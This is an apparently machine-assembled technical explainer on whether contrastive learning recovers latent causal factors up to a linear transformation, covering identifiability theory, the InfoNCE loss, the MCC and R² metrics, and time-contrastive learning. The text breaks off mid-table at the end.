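# Whether contrastive learning recovers latent causal factors up to a linear transformation

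## Contrastive learning and the problem of recovering hidden factors

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The training examples are pairs of related observations, such as two crops of one photograph, and the network learns to pick out an observation's partner from a set that also contains unrelated observations. For each observation, the trained network outputs a list of numbers, called a representation, that is useful for other tasks. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained a network this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then fitted a linear classifier to its representations. The classifier labelled 76.5% of test images correctly, which matched a standard network trained on the labels from the start.

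One explanation is that the network has recovered the hidden quantities that generated the data, or at least a linear function of them. Such recovery has been proved under certain assumptions. It is harder to determine how often those assumptions hold and whether the recovered quantities cause anything.

### One scene, ten hidden numbers

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DIdent, a dataset of images whose hidden factors are known, made with the graphics program Blender. Each image shows one coloured object above a coloured ground, under a coloured spotlight. Ten numbers determine the scene: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, one each for the hues of the object and the ground, and two for the spotlight's position and colour.

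Those ten numbers are the latent factors, written as a vector $z$. The renderer is the mixing function $g$, which turns them into a picture $x = g(z)$. It mixes the factors in the sense that the brightness of a single pixel on the object depends on the lamp's position and colour and on the object's orientation. A picture has 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, or about 150,000 numbers, all determined by the ten factors.

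The encoder $f$ is the network being trained. It maps a picture $x$ to a representation $f(x)$ without access to $z$ or $g$. The recovery map $h = f \circ g$ takes the true factors of a scene to the representation of its picture. If $h(z) = z$, recovery is perfect. If $h(z) = Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$, the representation preserves all ten factors but mixes them linearly. With 3DIdent, we can compute $h(z)$ by choosing $z$, rendering it and encoding the picture, and then compare the result with $z$. We can't do this with photographs because we have no renderer for them.

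Two distributions complete the set-up. The marginal $p(z)$ describes how often each scene appears in the dataset. In 3DIdent, for which Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 250,000 pictures, it is uniform over a ten-dimensional box. The pair conditional $p(\tilde z \mid z)$ describes how often each scene appears as the partner of a given scene $z$. It might be a bell curve around $z$, so that the partner shows the same object slightly moved, turned and recoloured.

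The theory also requires $g$ to be injective, meaning that two different scenes never produce the same image. This fails if the object is a plain, evenly coloured ball. Rotating the ball does not change the image, so no encoder could recover its rotation.

### Positive pairs, negatives and augmentations

A scene's picture $x$ (the anchor) and its partner's picture $\tilde x$ form a positive pair. A negative sample is a picture drawn from the whole dataset independently of the anchor.

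No one can change $z$ directly in ordinary photographs, so practitioners alter the picture instead, using changes called augmentations. Chen and colleagues used random crops (resized back to full size), random colour distortion and blur, and treated two altered versions of one photograph as a positive pair. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes an augmentation as a change in the latent factors. The altered picture $\tilde x$ has factors $\tilde z = g^{-1}(\tilde x)$, so a random choice of alterations induces a pair conditional. (The paper swaps the letters used here, writing $f$ for the mixing function and $g$ for the encoder.) This step assumes that $g$ could have produced the altered picture from some scene, which seems reasonable for a small shift of the camera but is at best roughly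 true for a photograph with randomly distorted colours.

### The InfoNCE loss, worked once by hand

The usual training objective is InfoNCE, the cross-entropy for picking the positive out of a set that also holds $M$ negatives $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

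The expectation is over positive pairs and negatives. Representations usually have length 1, so the dot product $f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in angle. This is still the common form of the loss. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) starts from the same formula and proposes corrections to it.

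Take a two-dimensional representation, $\tau = 0.5$, and an anchor at $(1, 0)$.

| Candidate | Representation | Dot product with anchor | Divided by τ | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 |
| First negative | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second negative | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.30 |

The exponentials add up to 6.25. The positive's share is 4.95/6.25 = 0.79, so the loss is −log 0.79 ≈ 0.23. An encoder that mapped every picture to the same point would give the positive a share of one third and a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10, so collapse is a bad solution. Moving the positive onto the anchor would lower the loss to about 0.16.

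Turning all four vectors by the same angle changes none of their dot products, so the loss stays the same. InfoNCE therefore cannot determine a representation's orientation.

### Where the idea came from

The contrastive task began as an ordinary classification problem with made-up classes. *Unsupervised feature learning by augmenting single images* (2013) built each class from altered copies of a single image patch. In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues developed the method with 8,000 to 16,000 classes, each containing 100 or 150 copies of one patch. They shifted, rescaled and recoloured the copies, and rotated them by up to 20 degrees. They acknowledged that a network that learns to ignore colour changes will be poor at telling black panthers from pumas.

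Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, treated each of ImageNet's 1.2 million images as its own class. They had observed that a classifier trained on labels, when shown a leopard, scores "jaguar" far above "bookcase", although the labels don't indicate that leopards resemble jaguars. The classifier must have learned the similarity from the images, which suggested that category labels might be unnecessary. Wu and colleagues replaced the weight vector that an ordinary classifier keeps for each class with a stored representation of each image, and approximated the sum over all images with 4,096 random negatives. On CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten categories, they could compare the two designs without the approximation. Nearest-neighbour classification of test images was 63.0% accurate with weight vectors and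 80.8% accurate with stored representations.

In the same year van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave InfoNCE its name. Their positives are later parts of the same signal, such as the next fraction of a second of speech. One of their measurements bears on linearity. A linear classifier on the learned representation identified speech sounds with 64.6% accuracy, and a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, so some of the information was present in a form that a linear readout missed. (Speech sounds are categories that people defined, and nothing guarantees that they are linear in whatever factors generate a waveform.)

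SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, simplified the recipe. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ augmented views, and for each positive pair the other $2(N-1)$ views serve as negatives, or 16,382 at the largest batch size of 8,192. The choice of augmentations matters a lot. Crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and a histogram of pixel values is enough to tell photographs apart, so a network trained with cropping alone can match positive pairs by colour and learn little else. Colour distortion removes that shortcut. SimCLR also applies the loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which Chen and colleagues discard after training. A theorem about the minimiser of InfoNCE therefore strictly describes the output of the projection head.

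Van den Oord and colleagues also worked out what the loss pushes the scores towards, and the rest of the theory builds on this. Given the anchor $x$ and candidates $x_0, \dots, x_M$, exactly one of which is the positive, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is candidate $i$:

$$P(i \mid x, x_0, \dots, x_M) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x)/p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid x)/p(x_j)}$$

The best possible encoder makes the share inside InfoNCE equal to this probability. Its exponentiated scores must therefore be proportional to the density ratio $p(\tilde x \mid x)/p(\tilde x)$, whatever the number of negatives. Passing from pictures to latent factors multiplies the top and bottom of that ratio by the same volume factor, which cancels. At the optimum, then,

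$$\frac{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)}{\tau} = \log p(\tilde z \mid z) - \log p(\tilde z) + c(z),$$

where $c(z)$ does not depend on the candidate. The left side contains the recovery map and the right side contains only the two distributions of the latent factors. The encoder has to be flexible enough to satisfy the equation, which is an assumption of its own.

### Why single observations are not enough

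Could a better method recover $z$ without the pairs, using only single pictures drawn independently from the same distribution?

In general, hidden factors cannot be recovered from the data alone. A model is identifiable if different settings of its unknowns always produce different data distributions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the problem to classical factor analysis, where the mixing is linear and the factors are independent Gaussians. Rotating these factors leaves their distribution unchanged, so the correct rotation cannot be determined from the data. If the mixing is linear and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) recovers them up to order and scale.

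When the mixing is nonlinear, assuming that the factors are independent is not enough to recover them. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gave an explicit construction of such alternative solutions, which is easy to follow in two dimensions.

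Let the factors be the object's horizontal position and the hue of the ground, independent and both uniform between 0 and 1. Convert each to a Gaussian score with the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.841 becomes 1. Rotate the pair of scores by 45 degrees. The result is again a pair of independent standard Gaussians. Convert back with the normal distribution function, and the outcome is a new pair of numbers $z'$, again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Here are three scenes with the same hue and evenly spaced positions:

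| True factors (position, hue) | Gaussian scores | After rotation | Alternative factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.159, 0.841) | (−1, 1) | (−1.414, 0) | (0.079, 0.500) |
| (0.500, 0.841) | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (0.240, 0.760) |
| (0.841, 0.841) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.414) | (0.500, 0.921) |

Changing only the position changed both alternative factors. If we call the conversion $a$, so that $z' = a(z)$, we can define a second renderer $g'(z') = g(a^{-1}(z'))$. When $z'$ is uniform, the second renderer produces exactly the same pictures as the first, with the same frequencies, so no one could tell the two apart even with infinitely many pictures.

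Locatello and colleagues were concerned with disentanglement, the aim of having one coordinate per factor, and for that purpose any blending is fatal. Linear recovery asks for less, since it permits blending. The construction defeats it all the same. In the table the position rises in two equal steps of 0.341, while the first alternative factor rises by 0.161 and then by 0.260, which no linear or affine map could do. (With Gaussian factors the plain rotation would be linear and therefore harmless. But rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin also preserves the Gaussian, and that map is not linear.)

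An older construction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues credit to Darmois in 1952, is blunter still. Take any two observed variables, keep $x_1$ as it is, and replace $x_2$ with

$$y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

the rank of $x_2$ among the cases that share the same $x_1$. The new variable is uniform whatever the value of $x_1$, and hence independent of it. By the test of independence alone, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, any observed variable could pass as one of the true components. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, add that the recipe produces independent components even when the true factors were dependent to begin with.

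The theorem covers arbitrary mixing functions, so recovery may still be possible on real data, where the mixing functions are not arbitrary. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may naturally settle on the right solution when the data have suitable structure. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Some models did find good solutions, but this depended more on random seeds and tuning settings than on the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify these models without knowing the true factors.

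One way to make the factors recoverable is to restrict the mixing function $g$. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that in two dimensions, if $g$ preserves angles and meets some further conditions, the solution is unique up to a rotation. Gresele and colleagues propose that the factors' influences on the observation should be orthogonal. Contrastive learning places almost no restrictions on $g$ but requires richer data.

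### What pairs add

In the example of the two renderers, suppose that partners lie near each other in the true factors $z$, with a likelihood that falls off with distance in the same way everywhere. Moving the object from 0.500 to 0.841 is a step of 0.341 at any hue. In the alternative factors $z'$, that step has length 0.368 when the hue is 0.500 and 0.306 when the hue is 0.841. The fall-off is uniform in $z$ but uneven in $z'$, so anyone who knows that it should be uniform can reject $z'$.

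This requires an assumption about the pair conditional. Without one, the pairs could not distinguish the two renderers, because the second renderer, with its own uneven conditional, generates the same pairs. The pairs also have to be informative. If partners were independent draws from the marginal, the density ratio would equal 1 everywhere and the optimal scores would contain no information about $z$.

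### Causal variables, and the question

So far "factor" has meant any number that goes into the renderer. A latent factor is a causal variable if it has its own equation in a structural causal model and someone could intervene on it separately. A structural causal model is a list of equations, one per variable, each of which computes its variable from its direct causes and a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms. For example, suppose a stagehand picks the lamp's colour to suit the object. The object's hue is $z_1 := u_1$ and the lamp's hue is $z_2 := m(z_1, u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the noise terms and $m$ is the stagehand's rule for choosing the colour. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Forcing the lamp to be red doesn't affect the object's hue, but repainting the object changes the lamp's hue too.

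The ten factors of 3DIdent are causal factors only in a trivial sense, since Zimmermann and colleagues drew them independently and none influences another. But in most data, the interesting quantities influence each other. A representation coordinate equal to $0.6 z_1 + 0.8 z_2$ would then be a linear function of the factors without being a causal variable itself.

The question is therefore what function $h$ of the true factors an encoder computes when it attains the lowest possible InfoNCE loss on unlimited data. At best, $h$ can recover $z$ up to a rotation, because rotating every representation leaves the loss unchanged. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, for one particular choice of marginal and pair conditional, $h$ does recover $z$ up to a rotation and a constant scale.

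## Recovery up to a linear transformation and how it is measured

A recovery theorem shows that the recovery map $h$ of every optimal encoder belongs to a chosen class of maps. A smaller class determines the factors more precisely but, according to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), generally requires stronger assumptions. The four relevant classes are listed below from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

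| Degree of recovery | Recovery map | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | $h(z) = PDz$, where $P$ reorders the factors and $D$ rescales each one | Order, sign and unit of each factor |
| Orthogonal | $h(z) = Rz$ with $R^\top R = I$ | Orientation of the axes |
| Affine | $h(z) = Az + b$ with $A$ invertible | Orientation, stretching and origin |
| Block | $h_B(z) = \phi(z_B)$ with $\phi$ invertible, for a group of factors $z_B$ | How the factors are laid out within the group |

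3DIdent has ten factors. If a representation of ten numbers recovers them up to permutation and rescaling, one coordinate encodes only the hue of the ground. A user can find that coordinate by looking at a few pictures and then sort the whole dataset by hue.

Under orthogonal recovery, every coordinate may mix all ten factors, but the representation preserves distances and angles. A scene therefore has the same nearest neighbours in the representation as in $z$, and similarity search and clustering work as well as they would on $z$.

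Affine recovery does not preserve distances, because $A$ may stretch one direction a hundredfold. Equal steps in a factor still produce equal steps in the representation, and each factor is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. If recovery is exact, eleven labelled scenes (in general position) are enough to find the ten weights and the constant, and the user can then calculate the factor for every other picture. However, if a coordinate mixes two factors, it may be unclear which one causes the other.

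Block recovery of the object's position would give three coordinates that depend on position alone but may warp it. They can be used to tell whether two objects are in the same place, but a linear readout of height may fail. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that a warped copy of a common cause of a treatment and its outcome is enough to adjust for that cause. If the treatment or outcome itself is warped, however, the average treatment effect can't be estimated, because its size depends on the units.

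The ranking is approximate. Rescaling the factors by different amounts changes distances, so permutation with rescaling is not a special case of orthogonal recovery. An affine map may also mix position with hue, so affine recovery does not guarantee block recovery of position.

Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that each output of a classifier trained on labels encodes exactly one factor, rather than an affine mix of several, if the factors are non-negative with exponential distributions, the outputs are non-negative and as small as possible, and some further conditions hold. In their experiments, every network reached near-perfect linear recovery. Only networks with non-negative outputs, trained on such exponential factors, then reached one factor per coordinate, and they did so slowly. When the factors lay on a sphere, as in much of the contrastive theory, the outputs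 still mixed several factors.

### Two scores and a rotation by 45 degrees

Researchers who know the true factors usually report one of two scores. For the R² score, they fit a linear regression that predicts each factor from the whole representation. If $\hat z_i$ is the prediction of factor $z_i$, then

$$R^2_i = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(z_i - \hat z_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)},$$

and the score is the average over factors. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they pair each factor with a coordinate of its own, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest total correlation:

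$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{d} \max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\mathrm{corr}\left(z_i, h_{\pi(i)}(z)\right)\right|.$$

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent with variance 1, and let the encoder rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$h_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Since $z_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $z_2 = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt 2$, a linear regression predicts both factors exactly, so R² is 1. Every correlation between a factor and a coordinate is $1/\sqrt 2$ in absolute value, so either way of pairing factors with coordinates gives an MCC of about 0.71. With four factors, a rotation that spreads each factor evenly over all coordinates would lower MCC to 0.5 and leave R² at 1.

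R² is therefore the right score for a theorem that guarantees recovery up to a rotation or an affine map, and a low MCC does not count against such a theorem. MCC measures whether each coordinate matches a single factor, but it stays high when the factors are slightly mixed. A 10-degree rotation still scores 0.98, even though each coordinate then includes the wrong factor with a weight of 0.17.

### Agreement between networks and agreement with the truth

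"Linear identifiability" can mean two different things. In this subject it usually means that the representation is a linear function of the true factors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) use the term differently in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, where they prove that two trained networks are linear functions of each other.

Their theorem covers models that pick the right candidate $y$ out of a set $S$, given an observation $x$:

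$$p(y \mid x, S) = \frac{e^{f(x)^\top w(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{f(x)^\top w(y')}}$$

Here $f$ and $w$ are networks that each output $M$ numbers. InfoNCE fits this form, with the same encoder in both roles and the temperature absorbed into $w$. Ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 also fit it, where $w(y)$ is a stored vector for the class or the next word.

Suppose two models, $(f^*, w^*)$ and $(f', w')$, assign the same probabilities everywhere. Take any two candidates $y_A$ and $y_B$ and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

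$$\left(w'(y_A) - w'(y_B)\right)^\top f'(x) = \left(w^*(y_A) - w^*(y_B)\right)^\top f^*(x).$$

This is one linear equation that links the two representations of $x$. Now choose $M$ such pairs of candidates and put the differences into the columns of two square matrices, $L'$ and $L^*$. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^{*\top} f^*(x),$$

with the same matrix for every $x$. In other words, the log-odds between candidates are the same in both models, and each representation is a linear recoding of $M$ of those log-odds.

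The theorem requires $M$ pairs with invertible matrices, so the candidates must be varied enough. A classifier needs at least $M + 1$ classes, so the theorem can't cover a ten-class classifier with a 64-number representation. In contrastive learning, the candidates are observations, which are plentiful.

This proof does not refer to $z$. Suppose that the cubes of the factors, rather than the factors themselves, satisfy the assumptions of Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem. Every optimal encoder then learns the cubes up to a rotation and a scale. A linear map takes any such encoder exactly to any other, but none of them is linear in the factors.

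Roeder and colleagues' experiments also compare networks with each other. The comparison uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear maps that maximize the correlation between two representations. For networks trained to match the upper and lower parts of small photographs, the correlation rose with training time, amount of data and network width. Across four sizes of GPT-2, representations were more similar at the last hidden layer, which the theorem covers, than at three earlier layers.

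*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gave the two properties separate names. Let $f$ and $f'$ be any two encoders that attain the lowest possible loss, $u(x)$ the true factors behind $x$, $\mathcal{T}$ a class of maps such as rotations, and $\epsilon$ a tolerance.

- Statistical identifiability: $\lVert f - t \circ f' \rVert \le \epsilon$ for some $t$ in $\mathcal{T}$.
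- Structural identifiability: $\lVert t \circ f - u \rVert \le \epsilon$ for some $t$ in $\mathcal{T}$.

The norm is the largest error over the data, so a small average error isn't enough. A regression example from the paper shows that statistical identifiability doesn't guarantee structural identifiability. If the true relationship is curved and everyone fits a straight line to unlimited data, everyone gets the same slope, but the line is not the true relationship. By these definitions, Roeder and colleagues proved statistical identifiability up to linear maps. Zimmermann and colleagues' result is structural, but it depends on an assumption about the latent factors. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption without access to those factors.

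Nelson and colleagues included the tolerance $\epsilon$ to cover layers in the middle of a network, which a further nonlinear network $k$ maps to the output. It is not an allowance for imperfect training, since both definitions concern exact minimisers on unlimited data. They prove that if the outputs are identifiable and $k$ stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, then the middle layer is identifiable up to a rigid motion, with $\epsilon$ proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. If $k$ preserves distances exactly, $\epsilon = 0$.

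### Independent component analysis after training

ICA can resolve a linear ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues propose whitening the trained representation and then running linear ICA on it. Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, which reduces the unknown linear map to an unknown rotation, and ICA chooses the rotation. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the representation was identifiable up to a linear map with tolerance $\epsilon$, the result is identifiable up to order and sign with tolerance $K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2$, where $K$ and $K'$ do not depend on $\epsilon$. This guarantee again concerns agreement between networks. ICA recovers the true factors only if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the representation is already close to linear in them.

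Nelson and colleagues tested how closely pairs of networks with the same kind of training agreed. They aligned one network with the other in several ways and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair of networks | Best reordering | Best rotation and scale | Best linear map | ICA, then reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
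| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

If ICA resolved the rotation completely, the ICA column would match the rotation column. ICA closes 25% to 59% of the gap without using any matched examples from the two networks. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, which seems generous because its error is about three times that of the masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input.

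They also tested recovery of known factors, using a plain autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. ICA raised the autoencoder's average modularity, the degree to which each coordinate encodes a single factor, from 0.39 to 0.65 over four datasets. The best specialised method reached 0.59. Most of the gain came from computer-generated images. On MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot set-up, modularity rose only from 0.42 to 0.44.

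A last experiment used a classifier to detect whether a genetic perturbation had been applied to cells in microscope images. On plates left out of training, ICA improved on whitening alone for all six genes, by 0.004 to 0.025 in the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A random rotation after whitening did worse than ICA every time. The classifier consisted of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so its performance depended on the choice of axes. An unregularised linear classifier would have gained nothing from ICA, because it can undo any invertible linear map.

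### When the scores mislead

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. MCC was the main score in 25 of them and R² in nine. To find out when these scores are misleading, they defined representations by formula instead of training them, so that any misleading result could only come from the score itself.

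Correlated factors are the most awkward case for MCC. Let two factors have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let each coordinate contain one factor plus half of the other. Joshi and colleagues' formula gives an MCC for this pair of

$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}.$$

This is 0.89 with independent factors and 0.99 at $\rho = 0.9$, although the encoder has not changed and still blends the factors. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC approaches 1 for blended representations as the correlation becomes extreme. The 45-degree rotation is an exception, because its coordinate $z_1 - z_2$ becomes less correlated with both factors as $\rho$ increases. Its MCC falls from 0.71 with independent factors to 0.60 at $\rho = 0.9$, and approaches 0.5 in the limit. Yao and colleagues state that a linear mixture of causally related factors scores 1, which is higher than the formula allows.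 With correlated factors, MCC depends on the correlation as well as the encoder, whereas R² is 1 in all these examples.

MCC can fail to detect missing factors. Joshi and colleagues tested representations that kept some of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the rest. MCC was 1 even when only one factor was kept, because their version averages only over matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, as it should.

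R² can understate how much information an encoder retains when some factors are redundant. For example, a resistor has temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Resistance is a linear function of temperature, and $V = IR$, so an encoder that keeps only $T$ and $I$ retains enough to determine all four. A linear regression recovers $R$ from $T$ exactly but can't fully recover $V$, because $V$ depends on a product, so the score drops below 1. Joshi and colleagues found that even a nonlinear predictor missed a redundancy of this kind in their tests.

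Noise can also inflate MCC, because with many coordinates and few samples, some coordinate will correlate with any given factor by chance. For a representation of $m$ random numbers and $n$ samples, the best chance correlation is roughly $\sqrt{2 \log m / n}$. Joshi and colleagues warn against MCC whenever $m/n$ exceeds 0.1, and they report a score of 0.83 for pure noise at $m/n = 0.5$, though by their own approximation only a tiny sample could produce a score that high. The approximation gives 0.13 for 64 coordinates and 500 samples, and 0.20 for 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples. These values are still high enough to make comparisons between weak results unreliable. Joshi and colleagues suggest an easy remedy, which is to compute the score for a random encoder of the same size and report it alongside. R² stays near zero on noise if you fit the regression on some samples and score it on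 others.

Extra coordinates cause a different problem. An encoder that represents an angle by its sine and cosine preserves the angle (up to full turns), but neither coordinate alone is enough to recover it. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, MCC was about 0.85 for such codes with two coordinates per factor and about 0.65 for related codes with ten. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for causal representation learning, handles extra coordinates by scoring only those that best match the true factors. This doesn't help when a factor is spread over several coordinates.

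Joshi and colleagues consider both scores reliable when the representation has as many coordinates as there are factors and the factors are independent. They recommend R² for correlated factors.

### Why one decoded factor is weak evidence

Nobody knows all the factors behind a photograph, so researchers often settle for a linear probe, which is a linear regression or classifier that predicts one known quantity from a frozen representation. Even if a probe recovers $z_1$ perfectly, the representation may not be linear in the factors.

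Recovering one factor exactly with a linear probe does not show that a representation recovers all the factors up to a linear transformation, because the probe constrains only one direction of the representation. For example, if $h(z) = (z_1 + z_2^3,\; z_2^3)$, subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $z_1$ exactly, but $z_2$ enters only as a cube.

Recovering all $d$ factors from $d$ coordinates is far more demanding. If R² is exactly 1 for every factor, then $z = Bh(z) + c$ for some square matrix $B$. As long as no factor is a linear function of the others, $B$ must be invertible, and so $h(z) = B^{-1}(z - c)$, which is affine recovery. High scores that fall short of 1 are less conclusive, especially when the factors influence each other. Yao and colleagues consider a factor $z_2 = a z_1 + e$ with independent noise $e$. An encoder that represents $z_1$ perfectly and nothing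 else has an R² for $z_2$ of

$$\frac{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1)}{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

With $a = 1$, $\mathrm{Var}(z_1) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(e) = 0.1$, this equals 0.91. In their simulation, a representation trained to isolate one variable had an R² of 0.998 for that variable, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for two others it was supposed to exclude. They suggest testing instead whether a coordinate still depends on a factor when all other factors are held fixed.

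The argument from $d$ factors to an affine map also requires the representation to have only $d$ coordinates. Practical representations have hundreds or thousands, and with that many dimensions, linear decoding requires almost no learning by the network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two latent factors through a fixed random nonlinear map and then through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear regression on its outputs recovered both factors almost perfectly.

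They also propose running the regression backwards, predicting the representation from the factors. This is the more direct test, because linear identifiability is a claim about how $h$ depends on $z$. If $h(z) = Az + b$, the reverse R² is 1 however many coordinates there are. For the random network, the reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. For networks 1,024 units wide trained to output the factors, it was 0.78, or 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. The ordinary R² was 1.000 in both cases.

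A reverse score can be low without any fault in the representation, because a representation of photographs should contain much that no list of factors includes. The reverse test is therefore most informative on data like 3DIdent, where the list is complete.

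## Contrasting observations with time or another recorded variable

The first proofs that contrastive learning recovers hidden factors are older than InfoNCE. They pair each observation with an auxiliary variable $u$ recorded alongside it, such as the time, the experimental condition or a class label, rather than with a second view of the same scene. If a camera films a stage all day, for example, every picture has a time stamp. The object may move about more in the morning, and the lamp may change colour more in the evening. These changes in the factors' distribution provide information that single pictures lack.

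### What the classifier learns

Start with the recorded pairs $(x, u)$ and make a second dataset by shuffling the values of $u$ among the observations. Then train a classifier to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. It computes a score $r(x, u)$ and converts it into a probability $\sigma(r) = 1/(1 + e^{-r})$ that the pair is true. If the two datasets are equally large, the correct probability is

$$P = \frac{p(x, u)}{p(x, u) + p(x)\,p(u)}.$$

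For a given pair, the expected cross-entropy is $-P \log \sigma(r) - (1 - P) \log(1 - \sigma(r))$. Its derivative with respect to $r$ is $\sigma(r) - P$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(r) = P$. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x, u) = \log \frac{p(x, u)}{p(x)\,p(u)} = \log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x).$$

If a picture appears three times as often at noon as over the whole day, the best classifier gives the pair (picture, noon) a 75% chance of being true and a score of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

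The score has the same form in terms of the factors, because the volume factor cancels as it did for InfoNCE:

$$r(x, u) = \log p(z \mid u) - \log p(z).$$

The volume factor was the only term that contained the unknown mixing function $g$, so the theorems can allow almost any smooth invertible $g$. Training also never has to compute the factor.

### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into $T$ segments and trained a network to say which segment each observation came from. The last hidden layer is the encoder $f$, with one output for each of the $n$ factors. On top of it, a linear classifier computes $w_\tau^\top f(x) + b_\tau$ for segment $\tau$. With segments of equal length, the argument above shows that at the optimum these numbers are the log-density ratios between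 segment $\tau$ and segment 1:

$$w_\tau^\top f(x) + b_\tau = \log p_\tau(z) - \log p_1(z).$$

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent within each segment, and that each factor's density has the exponential-family form

$$\log p_\tau(z_i) = \lambda_i(\tau)\,q(z_i) - \log Z_i(\tau).$$

Here $q$ is a fixed function called the sufficient statistic, $\lambda_i(\tau)$ is a number that varies by segment, and $Z_i(\tau)$ makes the density integrate to 1. For a Gaussian factor with mean zero, $q(z_i) = -z_i^2/2$ and $\lambda_i$ is 1 divided by the variance.

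Add up the log-densities of all factors and subtract those of segment 1. The result is one linear equation per segment:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)\right] q(z_i) = w_\tau^\top f(x) + \beta_\tau,$$

where $\beta_\tau$ collects the constants. Stacking the equations gives $L\,q(z) = W f(x) + \beta$, where $L$ has a row for each segment and a column for each factor. If $L$ has rank $n$, it has a left inverse, and so

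$$q(z) = A f(x) + d$$

for some matrix $A$ and vector $d$. The matrix $A$ must be invertible, because otherwise some weighted sum of the $q(z_i)$ would be constant, which is impossible when the factors vary separately. Since the first row of $L$ is zero, the rank condition requires at least $n + 1$ segments.

### Two factors and three segments

Let two Gaussian factors have mean zero and the following variances.

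| Segment | Variance of $z_1$ | Variance of $z_2$ | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Row of $L$ |
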